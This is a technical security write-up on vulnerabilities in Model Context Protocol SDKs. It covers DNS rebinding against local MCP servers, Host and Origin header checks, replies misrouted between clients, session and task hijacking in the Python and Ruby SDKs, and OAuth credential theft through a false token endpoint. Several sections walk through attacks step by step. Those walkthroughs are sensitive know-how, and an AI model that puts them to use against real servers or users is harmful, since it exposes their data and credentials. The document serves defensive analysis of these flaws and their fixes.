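The same-origin policy compares host names, but the browser connects to numeric addresses, and the owner of a name can change its address at any time. A developer who expects the network to keep out other computers and the browser to keep out other websites may therefore be wrong about the browser.

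### DNS rebinding step by step

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into addresses. Suppose a developer runs an MCP server at `http://localhost:3000` and an attacker owns the name `rebind.example`. The attack then works as follows:

1. The developer opens a page at `http://rebind.example:3000`, perhaps by following a link. The attacker's DNS server gives the browser the address of the attacker's web server and marks the answer as valid for only a few seconds.
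2. The page loads, and its script waits for the answer to expire.
3. The attacker changes the DNS record so that `rebind.example` points to 127.0.0.1, the numeric address of localhost.
4. The script sends a request to `http://rebind.example:3000`. The browser looks up the name again, gets 127.0.0.1 and connects to the developer's own machine, where the MCP server answers.
5. The scheme, name and port still match those of the page, so the browser treats the MCP server as the same site. The script can send JSON without asking for permission, and it can read the replies.

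The script can now request the server's list of tools and call any of them, with no language model involved. The damage depends on what the tools can do. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026), an advisory for the Rust SDK, points out that MCP servers often give access to files and shells, which may let the attacker run arbitrary code.

The attacker must serve the page from the same port as the target, so they have to know or guess that port. HTTPS would stop the attack because the local server has no valid certificate for the attacker's domain name, and Model Context Protocol's *middleware/hostHeaderValidation* stresses the danger to servers without HTTPS or authorization. Success also depends on the victim's browser and operating system, according to the security company Tenable.

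He and colleagues describe an attack in which an MCP client reconnects to a domain name whose address has changed, and the attacker uses the client as a proxy into the local network. The advisories instead describe a browser that reaches an MCP server. The fix matches the advisories, because the new check runs in the server and would not protect a client that had connected to the wrong address.

### Checking the Host and Origin headers

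A browser copies the host name from the web address into the `Host` header of every request. When a page's script sends a POST request, which is how MCP clients call tools over HTTP, the browser also adds an `Origin` header with the page's origin. In the example above, the request would begin like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: rebind.example:3000
Origin: http://rebind.example:3000
```

A legitimate client on the same machine connects to `localhost:3000` or `127.0.0.1:3000` and sends that address in its `Host` header. The server can therefore keep a short list of acceptable addresses and refuse all other requests. The attacker's script can't forge this header, because browsers don't let scripts set `Host`. According to the Rust advisory, this makes the `Host` check sufficient to block DNS rebinding.

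An `Origin` check would also refuse this request but is less dependable on its own. MCP clients outside the browser, such as Claude Code and Cursor, send no `Origin` header, so a server has to accept requests without one. Browsers also omit the header from some simple GET requests.

In *Add support for DNS rebinding protections*, ddworken (2025) proposed that the Java SDK check both the `Host` and `Origin` headers. Another contributor, jgrandja, wanted to check only `Host`, since DNS rebinding works by changing the address behind a host name. ddworken agreed that the `Host` check was the most critical part but defended the `Origin` check as a second layer that also stops some attacks that don't use rebinding.

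In one such attack, a malicious page sends a request directly to `http://127.0.0.1:3000`, so the `Host` header is correct. The page can't read the reply, but a server that accepts simple requests may still run the tool. The server can block the request by checking the `Origin` header, which contains the attacker's site. The program dynoxide, which is built on the Rust SDK, added an `Origin` check for this reason, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE.

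CORS settings do not replace either check. After a rebinding attack, the browser treats the requests as same-origin, so it does not ask the server for cross-origin permission. In *Document and demonstrate allowed hosts and CORS policy guidance*, jeffhandley and Halter added guidance to the C# SDK project saying that CORS is no substitute for checking the host name.

### The advisories of December 2, 2025

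CVE-2025-66414 covers all versions of the TypeScript SDK before 1.24.0, and CVE-2025-66416 covers all versions of the Python SDK before 1.23.0. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) and NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail*, a US government record, give nearly identical conditions. A server is vulnerable only if all of these are true:

- It uses the HTTP transport, either in its current form or in the older form called SSE. Servers that use stdio are not affected.
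- It runs on localhost.
- It does not authenticate its callers.
- The developer has not turned on the protection, through `enableDnsRebindingProtection` in TypeScript or `TransportSecuritySettings` in Python.

Authentication blocks the attack because the malicious page has no valid token to send. Both advisories note that the project's security guidance already discouraged running local HTTP servers without authentication.

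Both flaws score 7.6 (High) under CVSS 4.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) shows that the TypeScript score reflects high potential harm to confidentiality and integrity, none to availability, and the need for the victim to do something, such as open a page. GitLab lists the same flaw at 8.1 because it uses the older CVSS 3.1, which has no separate field for conditions that must already hold on the target.

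### From an option to a default

ddworken had proposed the TypeScript check about six months before the advisory. ddworken (2025), in *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec*, left it off by default so as not to break existing applications, and called this "a good first step" towards having it on. The proposal was ready for review on May 29, 2025, and a maintainer from Anthropic approved it. Developers could then protect their servers with a few lines of configuration, but they had to know about the attack and find the option.

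The advisories classify the flaw as CWE-1188, the entry for insecure defaults in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaw types. The SDK's checking code worked, but it was off by default. Such flaws are hard to spot when reviewing a downstream project, because the project's own code contains no faulty line. Ordinary tests would not catch them either, because the server works correctly for legitimate users.

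In the Java discussion, the maintainer chemicL wanted the check on by default, even if this broke existing servers, because the MCP specification required servers to validate `Origin`. ddworken saw a good case for that but wanted to leave it for a separate change, consistent across all the SDKs.

The worry about breaking servers was reasonable, because a server may legitimately receive requests under many names, for example when it sits behind a *reverse proxy*, a program that accepts requests from outside and passes them on. But legitimate requests to a server that listens only on localhost nearly always carry a localhost name. The check could have been on by default for those servers alone, a change the TypeScript and Python maintainers made in December.

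This also makes the problem easier to fix than the stdio launcher problem. The SDK can detect a rebound request from its `Host` header without the developer's help, but it cannot tell when a command comes from a stranger.

He and colleagues partly blame the specification, which in their view left transport protections such as this one undefined. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the specification had a rule on `Origin` from at least May 2025 and the libraries did not enforce it by default. ddworken's proposal from that month already had "per spec" in its title, and GCVE's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026), the later advisory for the Java SDK, quotes the rule from the June 2025 specification.

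### Servers that still need manual configuration

In the TypeScript SDK, the new default applies to servers that developers create with `createMcpExpressApp()`, which sets up a web application with the Express framework. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)*, the function adds the `Host` check when the server's address is `127.0.0.1`, `localhost` or `::1` (the IPv6 equivalent of `127.0.0.1`). If the developer gives no address, the function uses `127.0.0.1`, so the check is on.

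Developers who build their own Express application have to add the check themselves with a function called `hostHeaderValidation()`. The transport class still has its old option, but the Model Context Protocol documentation for version 2 lists it as off "for backwards compatibility" and recommends using separate checking code instead.

These developers have to turn on the protection themselves after updating. GitLab's entry gives "Upgrade to version 1.24.0 or above" as the solution. After that upgrade, a scanner that compares only version numbers would stop reporting the flaw, even though a server with its own Express setup could still be as vulnerable as before.

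The Python update protects more servers without extra work from developers. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026), the protection is now on by default for servers created with `FastMCP()`, the SDK's high-level interface, if their address is 127.0.0.1 or `localhost`. Miggo, a security company, read the patch and found that it also covers `::1`. The patch applies the protection only if the developer has not supplied their own security settings.

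Developers who use the lower-level classes `StreamableHTTPSessionManager` or `SseServerTransport` directly still have to supply those settings. Model Context Protocol's *transport_security*, in the version 2 documentation, shows that the underlying code turns protection off if it receives no settings.

Neither default covers a server that listens on 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface on the machine, including localhost. Developers often use this address for servers in containers. A rebound request can still reach such a server through 127.0.0.1. In TypeScript, the developer can restore the check by passing a list of allowed host names.

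### The same gap in the other official SDKs

The Go, Java and Rust SDKs had the same weakness, and their advisories came four to five months after the first two. The table lists all five advisories.

| SDK | CVE | Advisory | Fixed in | Score (CVSS version) | Protection after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | December 2, 2025 | 1.24.0 | 7.6 (4.0), 8.1 (3.1) | On for localhost with `createMcpExpressApp()` |
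| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | December 2, 2025 | 1.23.0 | 7.6 (4.0) | On for localhost with `FastMCP()` |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | April 1, 2026 | 1.4.0 | 8.1 (3.1) | On for requests that arrive through localhost |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | April 7, 2026 | 1.0.0 | 7.6 (4.0) | Check available, but off in the version merged in February 2026 |
| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | May 6, 2026 | 1.4.0 | 8.8 (3.1) | On for all requests |

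Rust's score is higher because its advisory rates possible harm to availability as high, while GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) rates it as none for the Go SDK. The other ratings are the same, so the higher score does not mean that Rust's servers were easier to attack.

The Go SDK's fix requires the least from developers. pcarleton's *feat* (2026), the proposal behind it, was meant to make it hard to run an unprotected localhost server by mistake. If a request arrives through a localhost address, the SDK requires its `Host` header to contain a localhost name too. Existing servers get this check just by updating the SDK, even if they listen on 0.0.0.0. The check can reject requests from a reverse proxy on the same machine if the proxy passes on the original public host name, so its operator has to change the proxy's settings or turn the check off.

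One gap remains for Go servers that listen on 0.0.0.0. An attacker could point the name to the machine's address on the local network instead of 127.0.0.1. The request would not arrive through localhost, so the SDK would not check it.

The Rust SDK avoids this gap because it checks every HTTP request and by default accepts only `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1`. But after the update, a public server refuses its normal visitors until the developer lists the server's real host names.

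The Java fix is the weakest. Kehrlann (2026) added a check to the SDK in February 2026 but kept the default "permissive", so a server accepts any origin unless its developer sets up a validator. The validator also checked only `Origin`, although both sides in the earlier Java debate considered `Host` more important. The advisory lists version 1.0.0 as fixed without mentioning that developers may need to configure anything. Servers built with Spring AI, a Java framework with its own `Origin` validation, were not vulnerable.

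Version 1.0.0 of the Java SDK had a related flaw. It sent a fixed CORS header that let any website read its replies. OSV's *CVE-2026-34237* rates the flaw Medium (6.1) and lists 0.83.0, 1.0.1 and 1.1.1 as the patched versions.

The C# SDK relies on Kestrel, the web server in Microsoft's ASP.NET Core framework, which does not check the `Host` header by default. jeffhandley and Halter changed the SDK's sample configurations to accept only localhost names instead of any host name, and added instructions to the documentation. Developers get this protection if they copy a current sample, but may not if they start from an older configuration. In July 2026, Dev Leader's *Hosting an MCP Server in ASP.NET Core* (2026) still advised developers to set the list of allowed host names themselves.

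The Rust advisory lists related advisories for TypeScript, Python, Go and Java. It lists none for the Kotlin, Swift, Ruby and PHP SDKs, but that does not show they were safe. Libraries outside the official project had the gap too. For example, mcp-go, a separate Go library, had no `Host` check until version 0.56.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026).

### Playwright and the MCP Inspector

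Individual products had the same weakness before the SDK advisories appeared. Microsoft's Playwright MCP server lets a model control a web browser. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026), versions before 0.0.40 did not validate the `Origin` header, so a website could use DNS rebinding to call the server's tools. Jonathan Leitschuh found the flaw. Microsoft's patch checks the `Host` header instead, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9611*, and refuses requests whose host name is not on a configurable list.

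The Playwright flaw scores 7.2, slightly below the SDK flaws' 7.6, but the ratings behind the scores are very different. Its record lists low harm to confidentiality and integrity and high harm to availability, which seems odd for a tool that can read and click on web pages. This is a reason not to rank these flaws by small differences in score.

The MCP Inspector, a debugging tool, had a more serious problem. It consists of a web page for the developer and a proxy that connects the page to the server under test. The proxy can start stdio servers using a command it receives in a web request. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) records that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy, so anyone who could send the proxy a request could run a command on the developer's machine. The flaw is rated Critical, with a score of 9.4.

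Attackers could also reach the proxy without DNS rebinding. Tenable found that it listened on all of the machine's network interfaces, so an attacker on the same network could call it directly. Its CORS settings allowed every origin, so a malicious page could send it commands without changing any DNS record. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, Lumelsky (2025) demonstrated an attack from a web page through 0.0.0.0, an address that can lead to the user's own machine but that some browsers did not block.

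Some developers may have run the Inspector without choosing to. The Python SDK's quickstart instructions included running `mcp dev`, which starts the Inspector automatically. Lumelsky criticises open-source projects that depend on security warnings in their documentation, since this assumes users read them.

Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported the problem to Anthropic on April 18, 2025, in a report covering attacks with and without DNS rebinding. Anthropic was already working on a fix after an earlier report from another researcher. So Anthropic knew that websites could attack local MCP software about six weeks before ddworken's proposal for the TypeScript SDK was ready for review, and more than seven months before the SDK's default changed.

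Version 0.14.1 of the Inspector listens only on localhost, accepts only local origins, and by default requires every request to include a random session token created at startup. The token protects against more than the header checks do, because a program outside the browser can put any name in the `Host` header. The check in the SDKs therefore does not stop another program on the same machine from calling a server that has no login.

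## Replies and sessions that reach the wrong client

An HTTP server with many clients has to return each reply to the client that asked for it. In October 2026 the TypeScript SDK project published an advisory for CVE-2026-111770, a flaw that can send one client's reply to another. This can happen without an attacker when two people use the same server at the same time. Related flaws in the Python and Ruby SDKs require an attacker to learn the ID of someone else's session. The attacker can then send requests into that session or receive its data.

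### Two clients with the same request ID

SDK clients number their requests from 0. On the server, the transport object keeps a table that links each request ID to the web connection the request arrived on. When a result is ready, the transport looks up the ID and writes the result to that connection.

Suppose a company runs an MCP server that gives customers their invoices. Client A asks for its invoices, and a moment later client B asks for its own. Both requests have ID 0. If the developer created one transport at startup and uses it for everybody, the two clients share one table:

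| Event | Connection stored for ID 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A's request arrives | A's | The server starts to fetch A's invoices |
| B's request arrives | B's | B's entry overwrites A's |
| A's invoices are ready | B's | The transport sends A's invoices to B |

B's client is waiting for a reply with ID 0, so it accepts A's invoices as the answer to its own request. The table no longer has an entry for A's connection, so A's client waits for a reply that doesn't come.

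Requiring clients to log in does not prevent this. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-25536*, a record of the same flaw in the SDK's 1.x line, it occurs even if the server correctly enforces authorization on every request. In the example, A and B both had valid tokens and asked only for their own invoices, but the server then chose the wrong connection for the reply.

The two requests have to overlap and have the same ID. This may be rare on a quiet server, but tools that take several seconds make an overlap more likely, and low IDs come up constantly because every client starts from 0. A developer who tests with one client at a time will never see the problem.

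Developers can also cause a leak by creating a new transport for each request but sharing the server object, which holds the tools. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the full advisory for the 1.x flaw, explains that the server object keeps a single reference to its current transport, and each new connection overwrites it. While a tool runs, it may send progress reports, ask the user a question or ask the client's model to write some text. The SDK sends these messages through the current transport, which may by then belong to a different client. If that client has an open request with the same ID as the original request, it receives the message. Otherwise the transport raises an error. Notifications that don't belong to any request go to whichever client connected last.

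The advisory is inconsistent about final results. According to its checklist, developers who create a new transport for each request can safely share the server object if their tools only return results. But according to a more detailed passage, the SDK sends A's result through B's transport if A's request reaches the server object after B's connection has replaced the reference. Developers should therefore ignore the checklist's exception and create a new server object and a new transport for each request.

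### Fixed in 1.x, present again in 2.x

The 1.x flaw, CVE-2026-25536, affects versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and is rated High. GitHub published the advisory on February 4, 2026, but users had noticed the symptoms by July 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/typescript-sdk issues and pull requests* includes a public report, open by then, titled "Streamable HTTP Transport Mixes Responses Across Sessions".

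Since version 1.26.0, a server object refuses a second connection while the first is still open, and a *stateless* transport (one that does not use sessions) refuses a second request.

Projects that relied on the SDK needed the fix too. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), published on April 1, covers mcp-handler, a package whose versions before 1.1.0 accepted SDK versions older than 1.26.0. According to the advisory, mcp-handler's own code was not at fault.

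CVE-2026-111770 is the same flaw in versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the server package, and is also rated High. As KIberblick explains, it affects a server if more than one client can reach it over HTTP and its code creates the transport or server object once at startup. Stdio servers are not affected, and neither is the 1.x line from 1.26.0 onwards. Version 2.3.0, released on October 2, 2026, added the two checks that 1.26.0 had introduced.

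Anyone who moved from 1.26.0 or later to 2.0.0 therefore lost the protection. A server that shared its objects would have failed visibly on 1.26.0, but on 2.0.0 it would run and might leak data without raising an error.

The rewrite probably inherited the flaw from 1.x rather than introducing it again. GitHub's February advisory explains the problem in 1.x with a link to a file in the `packages/core` folder of the project's main branch, and that folder layout belongs to 2.x. The 2.x code therefore already existed in some form, apparently with the same weakness. Most likely, the maintainers added the checks to the 1.x branch and did not carry them over to 2.x. They could also have added them to both and lost them later, and the release notes for 2.3.0 do not show which happened.

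### Official examples with the unsafe pattern

Many developers who shared a server object were following the project's own instructions. The 2.x SDK comes with small packages that connect it to the web frameworks hono, express and fastify and to Node.js, the program that runs most JavaScript servers. According to KIberblick, each package's README included an example of the unsafe pattern until the fix.

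The fastify example in the Model Context Protocol documentation had roughly this structure, with names simplified:

```ts
const sharedServer = buildServer();          // runs once, at startup

app.post('/mcp', async (request, reply) => {
  const transport = newStatelessTransport(); // runs for every request
  await sharedServer.connect(transport);
  // pass the request to the transport
});
```

The developer makes this safe by moving the first line inside the handler, so that each request gets its own server object. The mistake is easy to miss because the example does create a new transport for each request, and a comment in the original points this out.

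Another official example shared the transport instead. The example code in the Model Context Protocol documentation for the 2.x transport class created one stateless transport and passed every request to it, as in the invoice example.

Model Context Protocol's *Middleware packages* lists "safe defaults for common deployment pitfalls", such as protection against DNS rebinding, among the packages' purposes. A comment in the fastify README also said that this protection was on. A developer who copied the README's example was protected against malicious web pages but could still leak data between clients.

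Other official pages show a safe pattern. In Model Context Protocol's *Serve with Express* and *Serve with Hono*, the developer supplies a *factory*, a function that builds a new server object, and the SDK runs it for every request. Whether developers learned this pattern could depend on which official page they read.

Performance may have been another reason to share one server across requests. Before version 2.3.0, the SDK converted the description of a tool's arguments whenever the developer registered the tool, so building a new server for each request meant repeating the conversion for every tool. Version 2.3.0 eliminated this repeated work.

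The maintainers corrected the README files and the examples in the code comments, but the corrections help only new readers. Updating the SDK through a package manager doesn't change the lines that a developer already copied from a README into their own code.

### Why affected servers fail after the update

Since the maintainers could not edit the copied code, they made the SDK reject it. The project's notes for 2.3.0, which Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, list what stops working:

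| What the code shares | After the update to 2.3.0 |
|---|---|
| One server object, with a new stateless transport for each request | The second request fails, and so does every later one |
| One stateless transport for all requests | The second request fails |
| One server object for all sessions | The second client cannot open a session |
| One server object that a factory returns again and again | A request fails if it overlaps with another |

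Most frameworks answer a failed request with a general server error. A plain Node.js server without its own error handling stops completely.

The last pattern in the table is the hardest to notice because the server still works as long as requests arrive one after another. A server with the first pattern also works under that condition if the developer's code closes each transport after the reply. Either server can pass its tests and then fail under real traffic.

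The SDK could have given every incoming request a unique internal number, which would have prevented the collision in the table without breaking anything. But a shared server object would still reference only one current transport, so notifications sent outside a request would still go to the last client that connected. GitHub's February advisory describes the 1.x checks as a way to turn silent misrouting into "immediate, actionable errors", and the same reasoning applies to 2.3.0.

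Semantic versioning would normally require a new major version here, but projects that accept only 2.x would not have received version 3.0.0.

This approach is less likely to create a false sense of safety than the fixes for DNS rebinding, which left some servers with a custom setup running unprotected even after the update. On 2.3.0, a server can't share objects between overlapping requests unnoticed. But a team whose server suddenly fails may go back to 2.2.0, where everything appears to work.

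According to KIberblick, developers can repair the code by passing a factory to the SDK's `createMcpHandler()`, creating a server object and a transport inside the handler for each request, or keeping exactly one server object and one transport per session. All three repairs also close the leak on older versions, so a team that can't update yet can still protect its users.

### Python sessions without a check of the user

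OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) describes CVE-2026-52869, a flaw in the Python SDK in which both HTTP transports looked up a session by its ID alone. The server checked that each request had a valid access token, but not that the token belonged to the user or application that had opened the session. Anyone with a valid token could therefore send requests into another client's session if they knew its ID.

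The transport determined what the attacker could read. In the older SSE transport, a client sends its requests separately and receives all replies through one stream that stays open. The attacker's request ran in the victim's session, but the reply went to the victim's stream, where the attacker could not read it. The attacker could still do damage with a request that didn't require reading the reply, such as one to delete a file.

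Streamable HTTP, the current transport, returns each reply on the same web request it answers. An attacker could inject a request here too and also read its result. If a tool returns data stored in the session, that result might reveal the victim's data. The advisory does not describe a way to read replies to the victim's own requests on either transport.

The flaw affected the SSE transport from its first release and Streamable HTTP from version 1.8.0. Streamable HTTP servers without sessions are not affected. The advisory also excludes servers without login because they never separated their users, so the exclusion doesn't mean they are safe.

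The score is 7.1 (High), and the attack is rated as highly difficult. An attacker cannot realistically guess a session ID, which is a long random value, and would have to find one in a log or observe it on the network. The SSE transport made finding one in a log more likely by putting the ID in the URL, which many web servers log.

Version 1.27.2 records who opened each session and compares this with the sender of every later request. If they differ, the server gives the same "not found" response as for a session that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't tell whether the session ID was real.

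The SDK identifies the caller by the OAuth client ID, together with the token's issuer and subject if the developer's token-checking code supplies them. The client ID identifies an application, and the subject identifies a user. Thousands of users of a hosted chat service may share one client ID. If the developer's code does not supply the subject, the update separates the chat service from other applications but not its users from each other. Developers who replaced the SDK's built-in login check with their own have to add the comparison themselves.

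### Stream hijacking in Ruby

A flaw in the Ruby SDK let an attacker receive a victim's replies. GitHub's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-33946, covers all versions before 0.9.2. The SDK stored one open stream per session. If an attacker requested a stream with the victim's session ID, the SDK replaced the victim's stream with the attacker's, then sent the attacker the tool results and notifications meant for the victim.

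The researcher who reported the flaw demonstrated it on the SDK's own example server. One client received a notification every three seconds until a second client connected with the same ID, after which everything went to the second client. According to the advisory, a victim has no indication of the hijacking, but the first client in the demonstration showed that it had been disconnected, which a user would probably take for a network problem.

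According to the advisory, the Python SDK refused a second stream for the same session. This protected a stream that was already open, but it didn't check who was requesting one. The SDK still had its own session flaw at the time, a missing check on the user, which version 1.27.2 was meant to fix.

Mondoo's *GHSA-5p9g-j988-pcwv* describes another flaw in the Ruby SDK, with a score of 8.3. An attacker with a stolen session ID could run tools in the victim's session, and the replies went to the victim, much as in Python's SSE transport. The entry lists version 0.23.0, much later than 0.9.2, so the earlier fix probably did not cover this attack.

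The session flaws gave an attacker different powers:

| Flaw | Send requests into the session | Read data |
|---|---|---|
| Python, SSE | Yes | No, replies go to the victim |
| Python, Streamable HTTP | Yes | Yes, replies to the injected requests |
| Ruby, CVE-2026-33946 | Not part of this flaw | Yes, what the server sends to the victim's stream |
| Ruby, GHSA-5p9g-j988-pcwv | Yes | No, replies go to the victim |

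The researcher also examined all ten official SDKs and found that only the C# and Go libraries tied a session to a user. Most of the others checked only that the session existed. The MCP specification recommended tying sessions to users but did not require it, and the researcher found no clear guidance on it in the SDKs' documentation. The comparison became public in March 2026, about four months before the Python advisory.

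### Tasks that any client can read

Some tools take too long for a client to wait on an open connection. The TypeScript and Python SDKs both had an experimental feature for these, called *tasks*. The client starts a task, gets a task ID, and requests the result later.

Python's default code for this feature did not record which session had started a task. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-52870, describes what any connected client could do on versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1:

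- List all tasks on the server, including other clients' tasks.
- Read their status and results.
- Collect messages meant for another client, such as a question to the user. The server deletes a message once it has delivered it, so the intended client never sees it.
- Cancel other clients' tasks.

The server supplied the task IDs on request, so the attacker did not need to steal or guess anything. This makes the attack easier than session injection, and the flaw has a slightly higher score of 7.6. But fewer servers have the flaw, because a developer has to turn the feature on by calling `enable_tasks()`.

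Version 1.27.2 puts a marker for the session into each task ID that the SDK generates, and each session can list and use only its own tasks. If the developer chose the ID, or their code wrote the task directly to the task store, the task no longer appears in other clients' lists, but anyone who knows the ID can still reach it. Another client could therefore reach a task with a simple ID such as `report-1` by guessing the ID.

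The TypeScript equivalent is CVE-2026-111767, rated High. It affects versions 1.24.0 to 1.31.0 of the 1.x package, but only on servers that use the `taskStore` option. According to KIberblick, updating to 1.32.0 is sufficient. The release notes describe the fix as a change to the SDK's in-memory task store, so developers who wrote their own store should check whether it keeps sessions separate.

Version 1.27.2 of the Python SDK tied each task to a session and stopped outsiders from using that session. With only the first fix, someone who had stolen a session ID could still have opened that session's tasks.

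### Identifiers as proof of identity

All of these libraries used an identifier to look something up and then assumed that the result belonged to whoever was asking or waiting for the reply. The TypeScript SDK's table worked only as long as no two clients chose the same request ID. The server can avoid such collisions between session and task IDs by making them unique, but a unique ID still doesn't show that whoever presents it is its owner.

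When a user logs in to an ordinary website, the site stores a random session ID in a cookie and accepts it as proof of identity, so whoever has the cookie can use the account. This works reasonably well if the site treats the cookie like a password, keeps it out of web addresses and logs, and lets it expire. The Python SDK put one of its session IDs in a web address. It also didn't need to rely on the ID, because every request to an affected server already carried an access token, and the SDK could have compared the token's owner with the session's owner.

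A safe lookup uses the identifier together with something that the client can't choose freely, such as the connection the request arrived on or the user named in a verified token. Request 0 from A and request 0 from B then have separate entries, and a stolen session ID doesn't work with another user's token. The TypeScript fix gets the same result by giving each client its own table.

The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions, so software that uses only this revision has no MCP session ID to steal. It still has request IDs, and developers can still share objects between users.

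GitHub's own MCP server, for example, had a flaw of this kind that did not involve an identifier. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes an optional "lockdown mode" in which the server created one object with the first user's login and reused it for all later users. When the server ran over HTTP, it made some of the later users' GitHub queries with the first user's credentials. An SDK that blocks sharing of its own objects can't prevent this, because the shared object belonged to the application.

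## Clients that send login credentials to the wrong place

When an MCP client needs to log in, it gets the login service's location from the server it is connecting to. A malicious server can send a response that makes the client send its credentials to an attacker. In September 2026, an advisory for the official Python SDK, GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99, described a flaw that allowed this. Updating the SDK fixes the flaw for applications where a person logs in, but applications that log in on their own also need a new setting.

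### How a client finds the login service

A client usually starts with only the address of the MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth clients* describes how the Python SDK finds the rest:

1. After the server refuses a request without a token, the client fetches the document that names the authorization server, or login service. This document is called Protected Resource Metadata.
2. The client fetches a second document from that login service, with the addresses it needs for logging in.
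3. If the client has no stored registration, it registers with the login service and receives a client ID, sometimes with a client secret.

The second document might look like this, in simplified form:

```json
{"issuer": "https://login.example",
 "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example/authorize",
 "token_endpoint": "https://login.example/token"}
```

The *issuer* is the login service's official name, written as a web address. The *authorization endpoint* is the page where the user logs in. The *token endpoint* is the address where the client exchanges the authorization code for an access token.

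This process lets a user add a server by pasting a single address, and the server's operator can choose any login service.

### A genuine login page with a false token endpoint

Suppose an application has a client ID and a client secret for `login.example`. A user connects it to `tools.example`, an MCP server run by an attacker, who also runs a false login service at `auth.tools.example`. With an affected version of the SDK, the messages could run as follows:

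| Step | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client | `tools.example` | Request without a token |
| 2 | `tools.example` | Client | Refusal |
| 3 | Client | `tools.example` | Request for the name of the login service |
| 4 | `tools.example` | Client | "`auth.tools.example`" |
| 5 | Client | `auth.tools.example` | Request for the login addresses |
| 6 | `auth.tools.example` | Client | Login page at `login.example`, token endpoint at `auth.tools.example` |
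| 7 | Client, through the browser | `login.example` | Client ID and PKCE hash |
| 8 | `login.example`, through the browser | Client | Authorization code, once the user has logged in |
| 9 | Client | `auth.tools.example` | Authorization code, PKCE random string and client secret |
| 10 | Attacker | `login.example` | The same three items |
| 11 | `login.example` | Attacker | Access token |

The user logs in on the genuine page, with the right address and a valid certificate, so even a careful user would see nothing wrong. The attacker's address appears only in messages the client sends in the background.

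PKCE is meant to make a stolen authorization code useless, but in this attack the client sends the attacker the random string along with the code. When the attacker sends both to `login.example`, the string matches the hash from step 7, and `login.example` can't distinguish the attacker from the real application. PKCE alone therefore does not prevent the attack, and the Model Context Protocol documentation gives the same reason.

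### The Python SDK advisory

The advisory covers versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 of the Python SDK, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, both released on September 7, 2026, fix the flaw.

An application is vulnerable if it uses the SDK as a client over HTTP, has credentials for a real login service, and can connect to a server that its operators don't fully control. It must also log in through one of the SDK's *providers*, the classes that handle OAuth:

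| Provider | Who logs in | Score | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OAuthClientProvider` | A person | 6.5 | Update and clear stored registrations |
| `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` | The application, with a client secret | 7.5 | Update and pass `issuer=` |
| `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` | The application, with a signed statement | 7.5 | Update and pass `issuer=` |
| `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` (1.x only, deprecated) | The application, with a signed statement | No separate score | Switch to one of the other two application providers |

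The first provider scores lower because a user has to start the login. The application providers are for programs that run without a user, such as nightly jobs. These providers skip steps 7 and 8 and go straight to the token endpoint, so a malicious server can get the client secret as soon as the job connects.

Servers built with the SDK are not affected, and neither are stdio clients or clients that attach their own tokens.

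Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the whole exchange in a test and obtained a valid token. The Hacker News reports that the token had all the permissions granted to the application. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* warns that a client secret keeps working until somebody changes it, so the secret may be more useful to an attacker than the token.

Many nightly jobs connect to only one server, which the developer chose, so the score of 7.5 may overstate their risk. But that server may belong to another company, or an attacker may take it over. OAuth is supposed to limit the damage, since the server normally sees only access tokens and never the client secret, but the flaw removes this limit.

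The advisory had no CVE on September 29, and apparently still had none in late November. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* had no entry for the flaw then, but it also omitted the Python SDK's task flaw, CVE-2026-52870, so the missing entry is weak evidence that no CVE had been assigned. A scanner that looks only for CVE numbers would miss a flaw without one.

### What each issuer check catches

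The attacker's document in step 6 can name either of two issuers, and each requires a different check. If it names the attacker's own issuer, `auth.tools.example`, the document is consistent with the address it came from. If it names `login.example`, the attacker is impersonating the real service.

The first check compares the issuer in the document with the address where the client looked for it. A document from `auth.tools.example` that lists `login.example` as its issuer fails. RFC 8414, the internet standard for these documents, requires this comparison, but the affected Python versions did not always make it. In versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, the client determines the expected login service before it fetches the document and rejects the document if it names a different one.

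An attacker who uses their own name passes that check, but the second check can catch them after the user has logged in. In step 8, the real login service can add its own issuer to the reply, in a field called `iss`. The client expected `auth.tools.example`, receives `login.example`, and stops before it sends the code anywhere. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, this check doesn't protect clients when an honest login service leaves out the field.

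The second check alone is not enough either. If the false document names `login.example`, the `iss` field matches, and the client sends the code to the attacker's token endpoint.

This probably explains why sources disagree about version 2.0.0. On July 31, 2026, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* listed that version as the only client in its comparison that validated the issuer, but the September advisory lists it as vulnerable. The SDK's August documentation says the SDK compares the `iss` field with "the issuer it discovered", which is the second check. The SDK trusted the discovered name too readily, so version 2.0.0 could validate the issuer as Zuplo reported and still leak credentials. The older 1.x line had no issuer validation, according to Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0*.

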